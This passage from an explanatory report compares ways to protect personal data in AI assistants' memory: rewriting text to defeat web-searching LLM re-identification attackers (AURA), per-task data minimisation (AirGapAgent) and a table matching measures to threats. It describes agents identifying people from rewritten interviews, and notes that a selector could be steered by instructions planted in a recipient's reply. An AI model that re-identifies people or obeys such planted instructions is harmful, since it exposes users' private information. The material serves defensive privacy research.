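| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| The generic list that Presidio uses | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No rewriting | 100% | 98% | 32% |

With the right list of identifying details, the rewriting method beat all 12 other tools on plainly stated facts. With Presidio's list, it did no better than Presidio, which left 41% of people identifiable and needs far less computing. So even with rewriting, somebody has to decide beforehand what is identifying.

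The 2% is also a best case because GPT-4.1 was the attacker, the editor and the model that tested the result. An editor that has learned to remove the clues GPT-4.1 uses may miss clues that a different model would use.

### Letting a web search choose the clues

AURA, a method that Li and colleagues published in May 2026, addresses the problem of the list. It is the rewriting method that outperformed Presidio on their 53 interviews from Anthropic's release. It works in four steps:

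1. A model with web search reads the original text and looks for details that could identify this particular person. It adds them to a standard list of eight attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth.
2. An attacker and an editor take turns, as in the earlier method. The program compares the result with the original and marks every passage that changed.
3. A model writes several possible replacements for the marked passages and leaves the rest of the text alone.
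4. The program tests each version with the attacker, rejects those that are too specific if it can, and picks the one that leaks least. If two versions tie, it takes the one that keeps more information.

The team tested the rewritten interviews against three agents with web search. They measured how useful the interviews remained by counting how many connections a judge model could still recover between an interviewee's background and what they said. The table shows how many of the 53 people each agent identified.

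| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Attacker and editor, eight fixed attributes | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the same eight attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with attributes found by web search | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

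Most of the privacy gain came from searching for identifying details. When AURA used only the eight fixed attributes, it protected people about as well as the older method and kept 6.4 points more information, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 12.7 points. The last row used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, for the rewriting. Replacing words at random under a strict differential privacy setting stopped every attack but kept none of the connections.

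These results are the strongest evidence that rewriting can protect text from agents, but they cover a small set of interviews. Gemini 3 Flash could not identify any of the 53 people in text rewritten by another version of AURA, but an attacker with a true success rate of 5% would still fail all 53 times in about 7% of such tests. AURA also has no mathematical guarantee, and Li and colleagues recommend testing a release against several attackers because stronger models may find clues that current models miss.

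AURA has a further drawback for a personal memory, because its first step gives the unprotected text to a model that searches the web. Even if the rewriting runs on Dana's laptop, the search company may receive queries about a physics teacher and a harp. She would have to trust whoever ran the first step, as a research institution might with interviews it intends to publish.

Rewriting also removes details that made the entry worth keeping. Losing a quarter of the connections may be acceptable in a study of how people use AI, but Dana needs the exact medicine and lesson time. It makes more sense to keep the assistant's working memory intact and rewrite only the copies sent elsewhere. Anyone who already knows those copies are Dana's would still learn whatever the editor had not been told to hide.

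### Giving each task only what it needs

Dana's assistant can't mention her neurology appointment to the headteacher if it never receives that information, so withholding it is safer than giving the assistant her whole memory and relying on it to leave the appointment out every time. AirGapAgent, which Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues presented in 2024, applies this principle of data minimisation by restricting the context an agent can reach.

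Suppose Dana asks her assistant to tell the school that she will be late on Tuesday. A selector looks at the task, the recipient and the memory, and passes on only "late on Tuesday, arriving at 10:30". A second model writes the message from those words. If the headteacher asks why she will be late, the second model can't reveal the medical reason stored in memory, however the question is worded, because it never received that information. The selector must not take instructions from the headteacher's reply, or an outsider could use a reply to make it release more.

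Unlike a filter at storage, the selector can take the recipient into account, so for a pharmacist it would pass on carbamazepine and leave out the school. If it passes on five facts, the message can reveal at most those five, however badly the second model performs. This limit applies to each message separately, so an app that sends a request every day could still collect many facts.

Most of the evidence for the principle comes from experiments on other questions. In tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, models leaked less when they received less of the memory.

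However, ordinary retrieval selects entries by relevance, and a relevant entry may be inappropriate to share. The entry most relevant to Dana's lateness is the neurology appointment. A selector therefore needs rules about what each recipient should receive, or a model that has learned them, and either can make mistakes. If it withholds too much, the pharmacist won't hear about the other medicine Dana takes. Asking Dana to approve each release would catch some errors, but people soon stop reading frequent requests.

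A model's own judgement isn't a dependable substitute for such a limit. *MemPrivacy* cites PrivacyLens, a test in which models that knew privacy norms didn't consistently follow them when writing. Microsoft accordingly advises developers to enforce access to memory with fixed rules outside the model. It also advises rechecking retrieved entries for relevance, freshness and tampering before the model uses them, since an entry safe to store may not be safe to use later. Another approach, Firewalls, places several boundaries between agents that talk to one another.

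Limiting the information available for each task does not protect against a thief who gains access to the agent's stored memory. It also does not stop people from inferring private information from appropriate messages. For example, if Dana's colleagues are told that she will be late on the first Tuesday of every month, they may guess that she has a regular appointment.

### Which measure answers which threat

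The table covers the readers from the earlier discussion of threats. It assumes that each measure works as intended and that the user has no other protection.

| Measure | Thief or malware | Provider and staff | Courts and police | People and services the agent talks to | Recipients of a "de-identified" collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based redaction before storage | Protects most secrets | Protects most secrets; hides names from reviewers | Very little | Protects most secrets | Removes the quickest route to a name |
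| Excluding apps, pausing | Full protection for whatever it leaves out | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Encryption and processing on the device | Strong while locked, weaker once unlocked | Strong if nothing leaves the device | Depends on whether they can unlock it | None | None |
| Short retention | Limits the loss | Limits the loss if the provider also deletes | Limits what remains to hand over | Limits what the agent can mention | Little, once others hold copies |
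| Placeholders restored on the device | None, because the originals are there | Hides the masked values | Hides them only in the provider's copy | None, if the device restores them before sending | Similar to redaction, but with entries easier to link |
| Rewriting against an attacker | Only if it replaces the original | Some, if the rewritten text is all they receive | Only if it replaces the original | Some, for the facts on its list | Best of the text methods tested, if it finds the right clues |
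| Limiting data for each task | None | Reduces what each request sends | None | Strongest of these measures | None |

On the laptop, redaction and encryption each protect secrets that the other can't. If malware reads Recall's screenshots after Dana unlocks it, it can't steal a card number that the filter kept out of the store. Encryption protects a password the filter missed, as long as the store is locked. There is good evidence for both protections, since filters are good at finding labelled secrets and Hagenah did not break the encryption itself. To get the full benefit, the filter has to discard the screenshot too, as Recall's does.

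For requests that go to a provider, the tests support replacing secrets and contact details with placeholders and using a local model for questions that depend on a hidden value. For messages to other people, a developer could limit the data available for each task and give the assistant the instruction Kaneko and colleagues tested, which is not to assume or bring up personal facts. The limit would hold even if the model ignored the instruction. If a company wants to study many users, differentially private counts let it avoid sharing the text. If researchers need the text, AURA's remaining successes, up to seven people out of 53, are a reason to keep even rewritten entries inside a secure system.

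The evidence for these combinations comes from separate tests of their parts. Krčo et al. and Li et al. each attacked one text per person, and the MemPrivacy team measured detection without attacking the stored memory. Someone targeting Dana, though, could have months of entries, some screenshots and the chance to question her assistant. An editor that checks entries one at a time would also miss her Wednesday routine.
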